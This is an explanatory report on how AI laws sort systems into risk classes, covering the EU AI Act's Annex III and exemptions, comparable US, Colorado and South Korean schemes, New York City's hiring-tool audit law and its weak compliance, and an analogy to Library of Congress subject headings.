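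By November 2019 at least 30 other libraries and library groups had stopped waiting and added "Undocumented immigrants" to their own catalogues, according to the Alliance Cataloging Standing Group's *Providing alternative subject headings for controversial Library of Congress subject headings* (2019), a discussion paper for a group of libraries that share a catalogue. Yale and the University of Colorado Boulder put the new phrase beside the official one, while Bard College replaced the official one. Boulder's cataloguers had to run a script every month to update new records. One cataloguer in the group worried about a "slippery slope", since the Library of Congress's list had many other biases, and anyone who fixed this one locally would have to undo the work if the official heading changed. In January 2021 Harvard replaced the official phrase on more than 8,000 items.

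In November 2021 the Library replaced the heading with "Noncitizens" and "Illegal immigration". The 2016 plan had used "Unauthorized immigration" instead of the second phrase. The revision satisfied few of the people who had fought over it. Senators Ted Cruz and Mike Braun called it "Orwellian", and Book Riot's *Library of Congress Subject Heading Change Doesn’t Address the Real Issue* objected that "illegal" was still there. In 2022 SWAN, another group of libraries, reviewed the new headings and decided to add its own terms to them.

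### A gulf, a mountain and a lake

Political changes have since come faster. In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to call the Gulf of Mexico the "Gulf of America" and to restore Denali's former name, Mount McKinley. The Library's headings for places generally follow the US Board on Geographic Names, a federal body, as the cataloguing specialist Violet Fox explains in an article that Currier reposted. On 18 February the Library announced 45 revisions, in a list dated 13 February (Library of Congress, 2025). They also changed topical headings that mentioned the Gulf, so "Coral reefs and islands--Mexico, Gulf of" became "Coral reefs and islands--America, Gulf of".

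In a letter printed on the library blog Stephen's Lighthouse, a committee of the American Library Association objected that the new name was less than a month old and had no basis in published works. The Library went ahead with the change in March.

On 27 August 2026, amid a trade dispute with Canada, Trump signed an order renaming Lake Ontario "Lake America" (Rivers, 2026, *Trump decrees renaming of Lake Ontario to 'Lake America'*). In September the Library of Congress changed its heading for the lake to "America, Lake". Its *Tentative Monthly List 09 LCSH 2 (September 2026)* (2026) gave no period for comment and cited a 1947 law on standard place names. By 25 September Library and Archives Canada had created its own heading for Lake Ontario and told its staff to use it instead, according to Librarianship.ca's *Library and Archives Canada adds "Ontario, Lake (N.Y. and Ont.)"* (2026).

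Outside proposals move more slowly. The Library of Congress' *Tentative Monthly List 05 LCSH (May 2025)* (2025), which includes a change from "African American History Month" to "Black History Month", had a comment deadline of March 2026. The Library can fairly say that it followed its own rule for place names, but that rule means whoever can give orders to the names board can also change the catalogue. The practical harm may be small, because the old name stays in the record as a cross-reference. A reader who types "Lake Ontario" should still reach the books if the library's software follows such references, though some software does not.

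### Why new subjects wait

The committee based its objection about published works on literary warrant, the rule that a subject gets a heading only when published works need one. The heading's wording must come from those works and from reference books. The Library had used the same rule to justify the heading "Illegal aliens". Literary warrant keeps fads and personal enthusiasms from getting headings, and cataloguers don't have to decide which subjects deserve one.

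It also delays new headings. Someone has to write about the subject, a publisher has to publish the work, and a library has to acquire it. Then a cataloguer has to notice that no existing heading fits and draft a proposal, which may wait months for comments. The Library of Congress's *Tentative Monthly List 12 LCSH (December 2025)* (2025) was the first to propose "Complexity science", although researchers had founded an institute for the field in Santa Fe in 1984. It also proposed "Environmental DNA", for the genetic traces that living things leave in water or soil, although "Fecal DNA", a narrower subject, has a record number from 2020. Another proposed heading was "Dry goods stores", which were common in the nineteenth century. The wait evidently depends on which books reach which cataloguers, and little on how new or important a subject is.

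When libraries base subject headings on published usage, people who rarely publish wait longest for headings that use their own terms. Undocumented students had their own name for themselves, but the Library of Congress looked first to law dictionaries. Reports of past harm play a similar role when the European Commission decides whether to extend Annex III of the EU AI Act, and they also come late.

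### How far the comparison goes

A subject heading affects whether readers find a book and what they call its subject. A bad heading can insult readers or hide the book, but they can still search by title, and the heading doesn't require the author to do anything. Authors therefore have little reason to dispute their headings, whereas a legal category imposes duties and costs on a provider. Cataloguers can also give a report two headings without burdening anyone, but a lawmaker who puts a product in two categories may double the provider's paperwork.

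Libraries can also depart from a shared classification more easily than organizations can depart from a legal one. Harvard needed staff time and its own managers' approval to drop the subject heading "Illegal aliens". An employer or software company that dislikes a legal category cannot replace it, and an equality body that thinks a use belongs on the list cannot add it on its own.

Recognizing a category late also does less lasting damage in a library. Every book gets a number and a record, even if the number is a catch-all like 289.9, so cataloguers can go back and add a heading that did not exist when the book arrived. GPO planned to do this with its old records in 2021. If the Commission adds a use to Annex III in 2030, officials will have no such records of that use from 2028 unless a provider happened to keep them.

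## How do AI laws sort systems by task?

Under the EU's AI Act, a provider classifies its system before selling it, based on the purpose it intends the system to serve. The provider has to answer several questions in order. Is the software an AI system as the Act defines it? Does the Act ban what it does? Is it part of a product that needs an outside safety check? Does Annex III list its use? If so, does one of four exemptions apply?

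The first question, whether a program is an AI system, excludes some software that can do harm. An AI system must infer from its input how to produce its output. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), some automated decision-making systems fail this test. A script that rejects every applicant without a driving licence probably fails, because it only follows a rule that a person wrote.

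### Banned practices

Article 5 of the Act bans some practices outright. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, lists nine, including social scoring, untargeted scraping of faces from the internet to build recognition databases, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Eight have been banned since February 2025. The ninth ban, which is recent, covers nudification apps.

A provider doesn't have to prepare a risk file for a banned system, because it is not allowed to sell the system. Officials therefore have to learn about banned systems from complaints or their own searches.

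Small differences in design can decide whether a ban applies. Suppose software rates job candidates' enthusiasm from their faces during interviews. The European Commission counts recruitment as part of the workplace, where the Act bans emotion recognition, so this software is illegal. Software that rates the enthusiasm of a cover letter is not banned, because the Act's definition of emotion recognition requires biometric data, such as facial expressions or typing rhythm, and the Commission does not count text as biometric. It would still be high-risk because it evaluates candidates. Most systems that fall under an exception to a ban are also high-risk. For example, an employer may use emotion recognition for medical or safety reasons, but the provider must then meet all the duties for high-risk systems.

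### Products and their safety components

Article 6(1) makes a system high-risk if it meets two conditions. The system must be a product, or the safety component of a product, under one of the European safety laws in Annex I, which cover products such as machinery, toys, lifts and medical devices. That product must also need a check by an outside body before it goes on sale. Software that helps steer a surgical robot is a typical case.

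The provider has to produce much the same documents as for a system on the Annex III list, but as part of the product's ordinary safety assessment. The outside body that examines the robot therefore also examines the AI. Some of these requirements may overlap with existing product law, so the AI Omnibus gives the Commission until 2 August 2027 to specify which of the Act's duties it can limit for products whose own safety laws protect people at least as well.

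Whether a system is high-risk can depend on whether it counts as a safety component. The original definition covered any component that fulfilled a safety function, and any whose failure would endanger people or property, but it did not define "safety function". The European Union argued in recital 7 of the Omnibus, an explanatory note preceding the law's articles, that providers could not tell which systems qualified and that the high-risk class might grow beyond what the risks justified. Under the new definition, a component has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. A system used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control no longer qualifies.

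Software in a gas boiler might learn when a family is at home and set the heating to suit. Because this is a convenience, the provider can leave the software out of the high-risk class. However, the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* reproduces another new paragraph, which keeps a system in that class if its failure would endanger health and safety, whatever its purpose. If the software also controls the burner, and a fault could fill the house with carbon monoxide, it is a safety component.

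The case for the change is that requiring a file on every comfort feature would cost manufacturers money and make inspectors read many files on features such as thermostats. Providers also benefit from a definition they can apply without a lawyer.

A problem with the change is that the provider has to decide whether a failure would be dangerous before it does the risk analysis that might reveal the danger. If the heating software fails and leaves the house cold, most families will put on a jumper, but for an 80-year-old living alone in January the cold may well be a danger to health. The definition also protects both people and property, while the paragraph that brings dangerous systems back in mentions only health and safety, so software that optimises a machine and could wreck it without hurting anyone is hard to classify. Still, the change is probably smaller than recital 7 makes it sound,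 because the rule about failure survives. How much smaller depends on how strictly officials read "would endanger".

### The eight areas of Annex III

Article 6(2) covers systems that are high-risk because of their use. Annex III groups these uses in eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment and the management of workers
- essential private and public services
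- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- justice and democratic processes

A system can belong to one of these areas without being high-risk, because the Annex covers only the specific uses it lists within each area. Ranking job applicants is listed, but a chatbot that explains the holiday policy to new employees is normally not covered. Under essential services, the Annex covers pricing for life and health insurance but not car insurance. It also covers credit scoring of people but not systems that assess only companies, which the European Commission considers excluded even when a company's owner personally backs the loan.

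Some of the boundaries are surprising. Police software that tracks a man through a station by comparing his gait with a database of known suspects falls under the first area because it uses biometric data, but software that tracks him by his red scarf doesn't, though he is under surveillance either way. Classification can also depend on who uses the system. An employment agency's system that suggests vacancies to jobseekers is high-risk, but an app that a jobseeker uses herself to rank vacancies is not. The Commission's reason is that the jobseeker controls the app and no employer or agency is involved.

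A provider cannot take a system off the high-risk list by leaving the final decision to a person. Classification depends only on the system's intended purpose, and human oversight is one of the duties that come with being classified as high-risk. Describing the purpose vaguely may not help either, because under the Commission's draft, if a provider advertises a system for almost anything, its intended purpose includes the high-risk uses.

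### The four exemptions

A system on the list can still leave the high-risk class if it meets one of four conditions in Article 6(3).

The first condition is that the system performs a narrow procedural task, such as removing duplicates or sorting school applications by the year group the parents entered. The European Commission does not extend this condition to a system that labels documents "useful" or "less useful", because the label is already a judgement about the case.

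The second condition is that the system improves the result of a task a person has already finished. It may polish the wording of a decision or point out a contradiction in it, but it may not reach a substantially different decision.

Under the third, the system looks for patterns in past decisions or departures from them. Software that detects when a teacher starts marking more harshly would qualify, as long as somebody properly reviews the case before any mark changes.

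The fourth condition is that the system only prepares for an assessment. An official who decides on welfare benefits might use software that finds the relevant legal provisions. If the software also recommends how to decide a particular case, it is doing more than preparing.

A provider needs to meet only one of these conditions, and there is no separate test of how dangerous the system is. The Commission accepts that "certain risks might remain" in an exempt system. By the same logic, a company whose ranking software had treated applicants well for ten years could not use that record to get an exemption. The conditions use a system's role in the decision as a rough proxy for its risk. They are also narrower than many providers expect, according to Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026).

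None of the four exemptions applies to a system that profiles people. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. Simply grouping people by age or height need not be profiling, because it involves no prediction or judgement. The rule applies only to systems on the list, so an online shop's system can profile customers to predict which shoes they will buy without becoming high-risk.

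A system can lose an exemption by profiling someone other than the person the decision concerns. The Commission's draft describes software that compares a company's hiring decisions with its past practice, which might qualify for the third exemption. But the software in the example also evaluates the recruiters' characteristics, which counts as profiling them, so it loses the exemption.

### Three tools for reading CVs

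The company from the earlier sections might sell employers three separate tools: one that reformats CVs, one that flags gaps in them and one that ranks the candidates.

The first tool puts every CV into the same layout and stores it in a searchable database. In a very similar example, the European Commission considers the tool to be on the list but exempt. It calls the work a narrow procedural task but cites the provision for preparatory tasks, probably by mistake. A task that comes before the assessment can meet both conditions anyway. The company must record the tool's purpose, why the tool is on the list, which exemption applies and why, and why the tool does not profile anyone. It must then register the tool in an EU database.

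A program that only displays an applicant's unaltered work history may not be on the list, in which case the Act requires no such record, even though a recruiter might hardly notice the difference between the two programs.

The company's second tool is harder to classify because it falls between two examples in the Commission's draft. The draft exempts a program that checks professional licences against official registers and reports "confirmed" or "not confirmed". It treats a background-check program as high-risk. That program flags unexplained gaps in employment, but it also examines credit records and online activity and sorts people into low, medium and high risk.

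If the tool only prints "no job listed, March 2019 to June 2021", the company could argue for an exemption because the output is just a fact about dates. If the tool finds the gap by subtracting one date from another under a fixed rule, it may not even be an AI system. But if it labels the gap a warning sign or moves the CV down the pile, it evaluates the applicant, who may have spent those two years caring for her mother. Since the Commission wants the exemptions read narrowly, a cautious company would treat any tool that does more than report the dates as high-risk.

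The ranking tool is almost certainly high-risk. The Commission's draft gives the example of software that produces a "top 5 candidates" list. Recruiters' ability to overrule the list makes no difference, because in practice they start from it. The tool also profiles applicants, which rules out every exemption.

Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) summarizes the resulting duties as risk management, data governance, transparency, human oversight and registration. Besides preparing the risk file, the company must show that its training and test data meet the Act's quality criteria and describe the system's design and performance in a technical file. The tool must keep automatic logs and come with instructions that let an employer understand and supervise it. The company also needs a quality management system, meaning written procedures for developing,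 testing and monitoring the tool. Finally, it signs a declaration that the tool complies. The company checks compliance itself for employment tools, whereas an outside body would check the surgical robot.

Smaller firms may use a simplified form for the technical file. The employer has its own duties, such as assigning competent people to oversee the tool and telling candidates that it uses the tool.

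A company could try to avoid this by splitting the ranking tool into parts that look harmless. The Commission therefore assesses the parts together if their joint output influences the decision. The reformatting tool keeps its exemption only if it is genuinely separate and does not contribute to the ranking.

### Why the duties start late

The duties for Annex III systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. The Omnibus moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

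The main argument for the delay is that providers lacked the technical instructions they needed. The law presumes that a system meets the Act's requirements if its provider follows harmonised standards, which are detailed specifications from Europe's standards bodies. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing with updates to October 2026, the Commission asked for these standards in May 2023. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management.

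Several member states had also not set up the authorities that would supervise the rules, and the Commission missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for guidelines on classification. It published a draft on 19 May, less than eleven weeks before the duties were due to start. IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports that more than 110 European businesses were among those that lobbied for a two-year pause. A firm with twelve employees would have found it harder than a large company to hire consultants to guess what the missing standards would require.

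However, the standards bodies and the Commission caused much of the delay, and job applicants suffer the consequences. Software that ranks applicants in the spring of 2027 will have no risk file, though it would have had one under the original dates. Harmonised standards are also voluntary, so providers could have started from the text of the Act, as they will have to anyway wherever a standard is still missing.

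The postponement also widens an older gap. Systems on the market before August 2026 generally come under the high-risk rules only if their design later changes significantly. An employer that bought a ranking tool in 2025 might therefore use it for years without the provider ever producing the file. Systems for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2030.

Some delay was hard to avoid, because few providers understand the duties and few authorities can check compliance, so enforcing them on schedule would have produced poor files. But 16 months may not be enough. With 14 months left, the standards bodies had finished only one standard. If the others are still missing in late 2027, businesses could again cite missing standards to argue for a delay.

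### The unfinished guidelines

The Commission's guidelines were still a draft in late 2026, as far as public announcements show. According to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide by the compliance company Secure Privacy, the consultation was to close on 23 June but ran until 23 July, and the Commission planned to adopt the final text by the end of the year. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) lists the official developments up to 24 November, including a draft template for the fundamental rights assessments that some deployers must carry out, but no final guidelines on classification.

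Even the final guidelines will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Jones Day still expects inspectors to use them as their benchmark. If so, the Commission's examples will work somewhat like the US Census Bureau's index of rulings on causes of death. The Commission could then settle the case of the tool that flags gaps in CVs by adding one more example.

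### Lists outside the EU

Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, which the governor signed in May 2024, classifies AI systems by the decisions they affect. A system is high-risk if it makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", which is one that has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone's access to, or terms for, education, employment, lending, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. The bill's exemptions for narrow procedural tasks and for detecting patterns in past decisions are worded almost the same as those in the EU AI Act.

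Colorado's legislature postponed the law's start from February to 30 June 2026, and at the end of 2025 supporters and opponents were still arguing over a rewrite. The law's list is useful as a comparison, but the 2024 text may no longer describe the duties of companies in Colorado.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its category of "high-impact AI" covers systems that may significantly affect life, physical safety or basic rights in certain areas. The areas range from drinking water and nuclear facilities to hiring, loan decisions and the assessment of schoolchildren, and the government can add others by decree. A company must check in advance whether its system qualifies, and can ask the science ministry to confirm its conclusion. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

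The US federal category applies only to the government's own use of AI. In memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025, the White House budget office called AI "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. The office presumes that certain uses, such as screening applicants for federal jobs, are high-impact. It gave agencies a year to introduce tests, impact assessments and human oversight for high-impact systems, and told them to stop using any that did not comply.

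Federal agencies must also publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses, including many that are not high-impact. An ordinary use in a federal office therefore usually appears in a public list. The EU has no such requirement for its minimal-risk class.

All four schemes cover hiring in some form, but they differ on housing. Colorado's 2024 text lists housing, so software that scores prospective tenants for a landlord would be high-risk there. South Korea's list does not, although its entry on decisions that affect a person's rights might be broad enough to include a tenancy. The EU's Annex III does not mention private renting either, and tenant-scoring software would most likely be high-risk there only if it amounted to a credit score, for instance because it assessed whether the tenant could pay. A tool that lowered a tenant's score for a two-year gap in rental history would probably not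 need a risk file.

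## What happens when organisations classify their own systems?

Under most AI laws, the party that has to obey a rule is also the first to decide whether the rule applies. A provider in the EU judges whether its product is on the list in Annex III, and an employer in New York City judges whether the city regulates its type of hiring software.

Regulators let providers classify their own systems for practical reasons. No authority has the staff to inspect every product before it goes on sale, and the provider knows best what the software does and who buys it. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes this kind of discretion as common practice in regulation generally. The alternative would be something like requiring a licence for every program, including photo-sorting software.

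In *Rebuilding the pyramid*, Gil Gasiola (2025) points out that a provider who classifies a system too low leaves the risk unaddressed and may be fined, while one who classifies it too high follows stricter rules than necessary. Most providers save money by choosing the lower class, much as hospitals earned more by upcoding, but a cautious company might choose the stricter class when in doubt.

### Classifying in good faith

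Even a company that wants to classify its AI system correctly may not be able to. In March 2023, when the AI Act was still a draft, the German initiative appliedAI, which promotes the use of AI in business, tried to classify 106 systems from a public library of examples. Its study, *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023), covered ten business functions, from purchasing to legal work. A working group with partner companies had turned drafts of the Act into four questions: whether something was an AI system, whether the Act covered it, whether the Act banned it, and whether it was high-risk.

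The study classified 19 systems (18%) as high-risk, 44 (42%) as low-risk and one as possibly prohibited. It could not classify the other 42 (40%). The high-risk share of the sample could therefore have been between 18% and 58%, whereas the European Commission had assumed 5% to 15%.

The unclear cases were concentrated in certain departments. Nine of the ten systems in human resources were high-risk and 13 of the 14 in marketing and sales were low-risk, but seven of the ten in accounting and finance were unclear. Some of the questions were hard for anyone to answer. One was whether software that a bank uses to meet its legal duty to look for money laundering works on behalf of the police. Another was whether a program that predicts when a lift will need repair is a component of the lift if it isn't installed in it.

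The 40% figure is based on a draft that lawmakers have since rewritten, and the Commission has now published examples that settle some of these cases, so the share would probably be lower today. The systems were illustrations, not a representative sample of what companies use. appliedAI also had an interest in the result, because it wanted the negotiators in Brussels to make the rules clearer for business. Its discussions with European institutions suggested that most of the unclear cases could end up in the low-risk class, but it expected companies in doubt to choose the high-risk class.

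Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025), in *Self-Service or Not?*, studied how people apply the final text. All three worked at Siemens, and two also worked at the Technical University of Munich. They built a web tool that led employees of one very large company through the Act's questions and linked to definitions and worked examples. In the first round, 11 people each classified a real project of their own while at least two researchers watched. One project searched live video from trains for fights, and another ran the heating and ventilation of buildings. In the second round, 67 people used the tool alone while it logged their clicks.

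Twenty-one of the 67 reported difficulty with particular questions. Nine mentioned the question about whether another European product law requires an outside check. The Act listed 20 such laws at the time, and an engineer has to know what each one covers and when it requires the check to be able to answer with confidence.

The number who reported difficulty probably understates the problem, because people who are confidently wrong don't report difficulty. An engineer who knows the term "safety component" from machinery law may apply that meaning without noticing that the AI Act defines it differently. In the observed sessions, several people answered the question about banned practices by imagining how somebody might misuse their system, although the question concerned its intended use. That mistake would place a harmless system in too high a risk category, so not every error favours the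 provider.

Schnitzer and colleagues saw people misclassify systems but did not report an error rate. The participants had a purpose-built tool, which most firms lack, and they had answered an internal call for volunteers, so they may have been unusually interested. But they worked without the company's lawyers. They rated access to an expert as the most helpful support, yet only six of the 67 clicked the button for it, and they used the examples and definitions far more. The study also predates the Commission's guidance on what an AI system is and the AI Omnibus's new definition of a safety component, both of which may have made the task easier.

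### New York's law on hiring software

New York City has tried self-classification with real employers. Its council passed *Local Law 144 of 2021* (City of New York, 2021) in November 2021, and the city began enforcing it in July 2023. The law covers "automated employment decision tools", which are programs based on machine learning, statistics or similar methods that produce a score, classification or recommendation. To be covered, a program must also "substantially assist or replace" human discretion when an employer screens job candidates or chooses employees for promotion.

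An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and every day of unlawful use is a separate violation.

The audit is simple arithmetic. For each group, the auditor divides the share of applicants the tool selected by the share for the most selected group. The city calls the result the impact ratio. In the city's own example, a tool selected 412 of 797 white applicants (52%) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (44%), which gives Black applicants a ratio of 0.84. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in American discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate.

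Local Law 144 sets no minimum score. An employer whose tool scored 0.5 could publish the figure and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although other laws against discrimination would still apply.

Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This is statistically sound, because a single selection can change a small group's ratio substantially. In the city's example, the tool selected seven of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.789. One more selection would have raised it to about 0.90. But the exclusion works much like a residual category. Wright and colleagues found that published audits omitted 20% of the ratios for this reason, mostly those for Indigenous groups, so the public learned nothing about how the software treated these applicants, even though they went through it like everyone else.

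A City of New York rule from April 2023 limits "substantially assist" to cases where the employer relies on a tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

Suppose two employers buy the same ranking software. The first gives the ranking 40% of the weight and splits the rest equally between an interview and a work sample, so it needs an audit. The second weights all three equally and needs no audit, as long as the ranking never overrules the other two. An applicant could get the same rank at both firms but have the law's protection at only one. The employers set these weights themselves, and applicants normally never see them.

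According to the enforcing agency's guidance, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the law also does not cover software that searches a bank of CVs or invites people to apply, because those people are not yet candidates. Software that determines who hears about a job therefore needs no audit. The guidance also does not hold vendors responsible for auditing the tools they build, whereas the EU's AI Act puts most duties on the provider.

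### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

In the autumn of 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers for the documents the law requires. They searched as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. After checking what the students found and writing to the employers, Wright and colleagues had collected 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of these, 14 reports and 12 notices came from the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in the city at the time.

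The sample came largely from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about warehouses or restaurants. The students also did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants. Even so, 18 out of 391 is a small number for software that is widespread according to surveys.

Wright and colleagues give seven possible reasons for finding nothing from about 95% of the employers, so the study does not support the conclusion that all of these employers broke the law. An employer may use no such tool, or may send its notices by email, both of which are lawful. It may never have heard of the law, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have an audit and keep it private. It may have posted the documents where nobody can find them. It may also have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, which is lawful only if the employer is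 right.

A compliance rate is the number of employers that obeyed the law divided by the number it covers, and only the employers know the second number. If only the 18 employers that posted audits used covered tools, all of them published, but if 200 employers used such tools, only 9% did. The websites would look the same in both cases. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which the public cannot tell whether a missing document is a breach. The term describes what outsiders know, not a third legal status between obeying and disobeying.

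Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. This is weak evidence against appliedAI's expectation that companies unsure of their classification would choose the stricter class, because some of the 23 may have used no hiring software and most employers never replied. One company published an audit with a long disclaimer in which it argued that its tool was not the kind the law covers. It may have been the most cautious employer in the sample, or it may have wanted credit for an audit without admitting that the law required one.

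Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, which is suspiciously few. In a companion study, auditors said many of the tools on the market, if not most, fall below that threshold, and several said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Wright and colleagues also know of one employer that took down a report with ratios below 0.8.

An employer with a bad result has a reason not to publish it. At $1,500 a day, a year of violations would cost at most $547,500 if the city counts one violation a day, while a published ratio of 0.7 could become evidence in a discrimination suit that costs much more. Selective publication would explain the pattern, but the study can't prove it because no outsider has seen the missing reports.

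Later counts were higher but still small. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found that around 25 companies had filed audits by September 2024. By early November, Gerchick and colleagues (2025) had collected 44 public reports covering 116 audits. Reports from software vendors may explain part of the gap, but the city keeps no central register that would settle the question.

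The law did change some behaviour. Columbia News Service reported that some employers had stopped using the tools, even though the city had not yet brought an enforcement action, and one firm told Wright and colleagues that it used them elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. This may well lead to fewer biased rankings. It is harder to say whether applicants are treated more fairly, because the law does not require comparable figures for the recruiters who replace the tools.

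Wright and colleagues suggest removing most of the discretion by covering any system that turns job seekers' data into a score or ranking, regardless of how the employer says it uses the result. Annex III comes close to this because it classifies hiring software by its purpose, but the exemptions in Article 6(3) make classification also depend on the software's role in the decision.

### Who checks the answers?

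When organisations classify their own systems, somebody needs to check at least some of the answers. In New York, enforcement depended on complaints. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection asks complainants for the name and type of the tool and any notice they received. An applicant whose employer sent no notice will seldom know what the tool was called, or even that one was used, so more serious breaches are harder to report.

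In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's auditor, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises it. 75% of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline never reached the department. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same material. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

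These violations were potential, not proven. The difference between one and 17 still matters, because the department missed problems in documents that employers had chosen to publish, where checking was easiest. Checking employers that had published nothing would have taken much more work.

The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It agreed to interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate, which could directly reduce null compliance. Inspectors who see how a recruiter uses a ranking can judge whether the law covers it, which they can't do by searching a website. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to clients, reports that the department has gained money and staff under a new commissioner, and predicts more aggressive enforcement. Enforcement of Local Law 144 will depend largely on whether those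 staff visit employers that have posted nothing.

### When governments classify themselves

US federal agencies also classify their own software and publish the results in yearly inventories. Under the 2024 rules, an agency could label a use "rights-impacting", "safety-impacting" or both. An April 2025 White House memorandum replaced the two labels with one, "high-impact".

The change makes it hard to compare totals from before and after. Software that helps a federal hospital decide which patients to treat first might have had both old labels, so anyone who added up the two categories would have counted it twice. It now counts once. A use could also disappear from the total because the agency stopped using the software, or because officials read the new definition more narrowly, even though the risk to patients hadn't changed.

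Health statisticians face the same problem whenever they revise the International Classification of Diseases. They code one set of death certificates under both the old and new lists, which shows how much of a change comes from the list alone. Federal agencies could do this with a single year's inventory by labelling every use under both sets of rules. It would take some staff time, but readers could then distinguish changes in the software from changes in the labels.

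New York City's count of its own tools has a different weakness. A state audit of the city government's use of AI, reported by City & State (2026), found that the city relies on its agencies to report their own systems. A city spokesperson replied that the latest annual report had documented a record number of algorithmic tools. That record may mean that the city bought more tools or that its agencies became better at reporting the ones they had.

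### Should an exempt system appear in a register?

The EU partly addresses null compliance by requiring a provider that claims an Article 6(3) exemption to register the system. Officials can then see that the provider considered whether the system was high-risk and concluded that it wasn't. New York has no equivalent, so an employer that decides it is out of scope doesn't have to tell anyone.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to end this registration on grounds of cost and proportion. The argument was that a provider that has correctly concluded its system is not high-risk should not have to register it in a database meant mainly for high-risk systems. The provider would still have had to write down its reasons and show them to an authority on request.

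Without the register, an official checking the exemptions for hiring tools would first have to find the companies that had claimed one, and the claims would be in the companies' own files. A&O Shearman's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing on the negotiations, reports that the Council, which represents the member states, and the European Parliament both restored the registration duty.

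The final Omnibus keeps the duty to register but requires less information. In recital 22, the European Union calls registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability" and says that a simpler form would be more proportionate. The Omnibus therefore removes the short summary of the grounds for the exemption and the list of member states where the system is available, both of which were in the Act's original text.

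Losing the second item matters little, although a national authority may now have to ask whether a system is on sale in its country. Losing the first, the summary of the provider's reasoning, matters more. An entry will still give the system's intended purpose and the exemption the provider relies on, so a reader can learn that a company considers its CV tool a "narrow procedural task", but not why. An equality body or a journalist could have used even two sentences of reasoning to pick out the doubtful claims. Now only an authority with the power to request the full assessment can do so. Leaving out the summary saves providers little work, since they must write the assessment anyway, though some may have worried about showing competitors how their products work.

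Gil Gasiola argues that these exempt systems form a separate risk level, which the Commission's four-level pyramid leaves out. That is a fair reading, because they carry duties that minimal-risk systems do not. But a provider can still avoid the register, because the duty to register applies only if it accepts that its system is on the Annex III list. A company that argued its CV tool was never on the list would file nothing, and an official searching the database would find no trace of the tool.

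## Are general-purpose AI systems caught by lists of uses?

A company that wants to keep its CV tool off the Annex III list has to argue about what the tool does. The provider of a general assistant, such as ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot, can more simply argue that its product is not for hiring or any other particular use. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's 'Intended Purpose' Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* traces the difficulty to European product-safety law, from which the AI Act took the idea of an intended purpose. That law assumes that a manufacturer can state what a product is for, as a toaster's manual does, and safety checks start from that stated purpose. The provider of an assistant would have to list uses as different as writing wedding speeches, answering tax questions and ranking job applicants.

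The Act distinguishes the assistant from the model inside it. The model is the trained program that turns an input into an output. It becomes part of a system when somebody adds what people need to use it, such as a chat window, standing instructions and filters. One model can be part of its maker's assistant, another company's CV-ranking product and a bank's help desk. If a system built on a general-purpose model can itself serve many purposes, the Act calls it a general-purpose AI system.

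Annex III applies only to systems, so an assistant can be high-risk under the Act but a model cannot. Whether an assistant is high-risk depends on what its provider intends it to be used for, which is hard to establish for a product that people can use for almost anything.

### Paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines

The European Commission knew that this was a problem. In its 2025 questionnaire on high-risk systems, it asked how intended purpose applies to general-purpose systems. The industry association AIOTI quotes the questionnaire in *Targeted stakeholder consultation on classification of AI systems as high risk* (2025). The Commission gave its own answer in paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines of May 2026.

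Under paragraph 12, an official would read everything the provider publishes about the assistant, including the instructions, contracts, usage policy, advertising and technical documentation. If the provider describes it there as suitable for almost any kind of work, without consistently restricting it or ruling out high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of the intended purpose, which makes the assistant a high-risk system. The Commission adds that this applies "in particular" where such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

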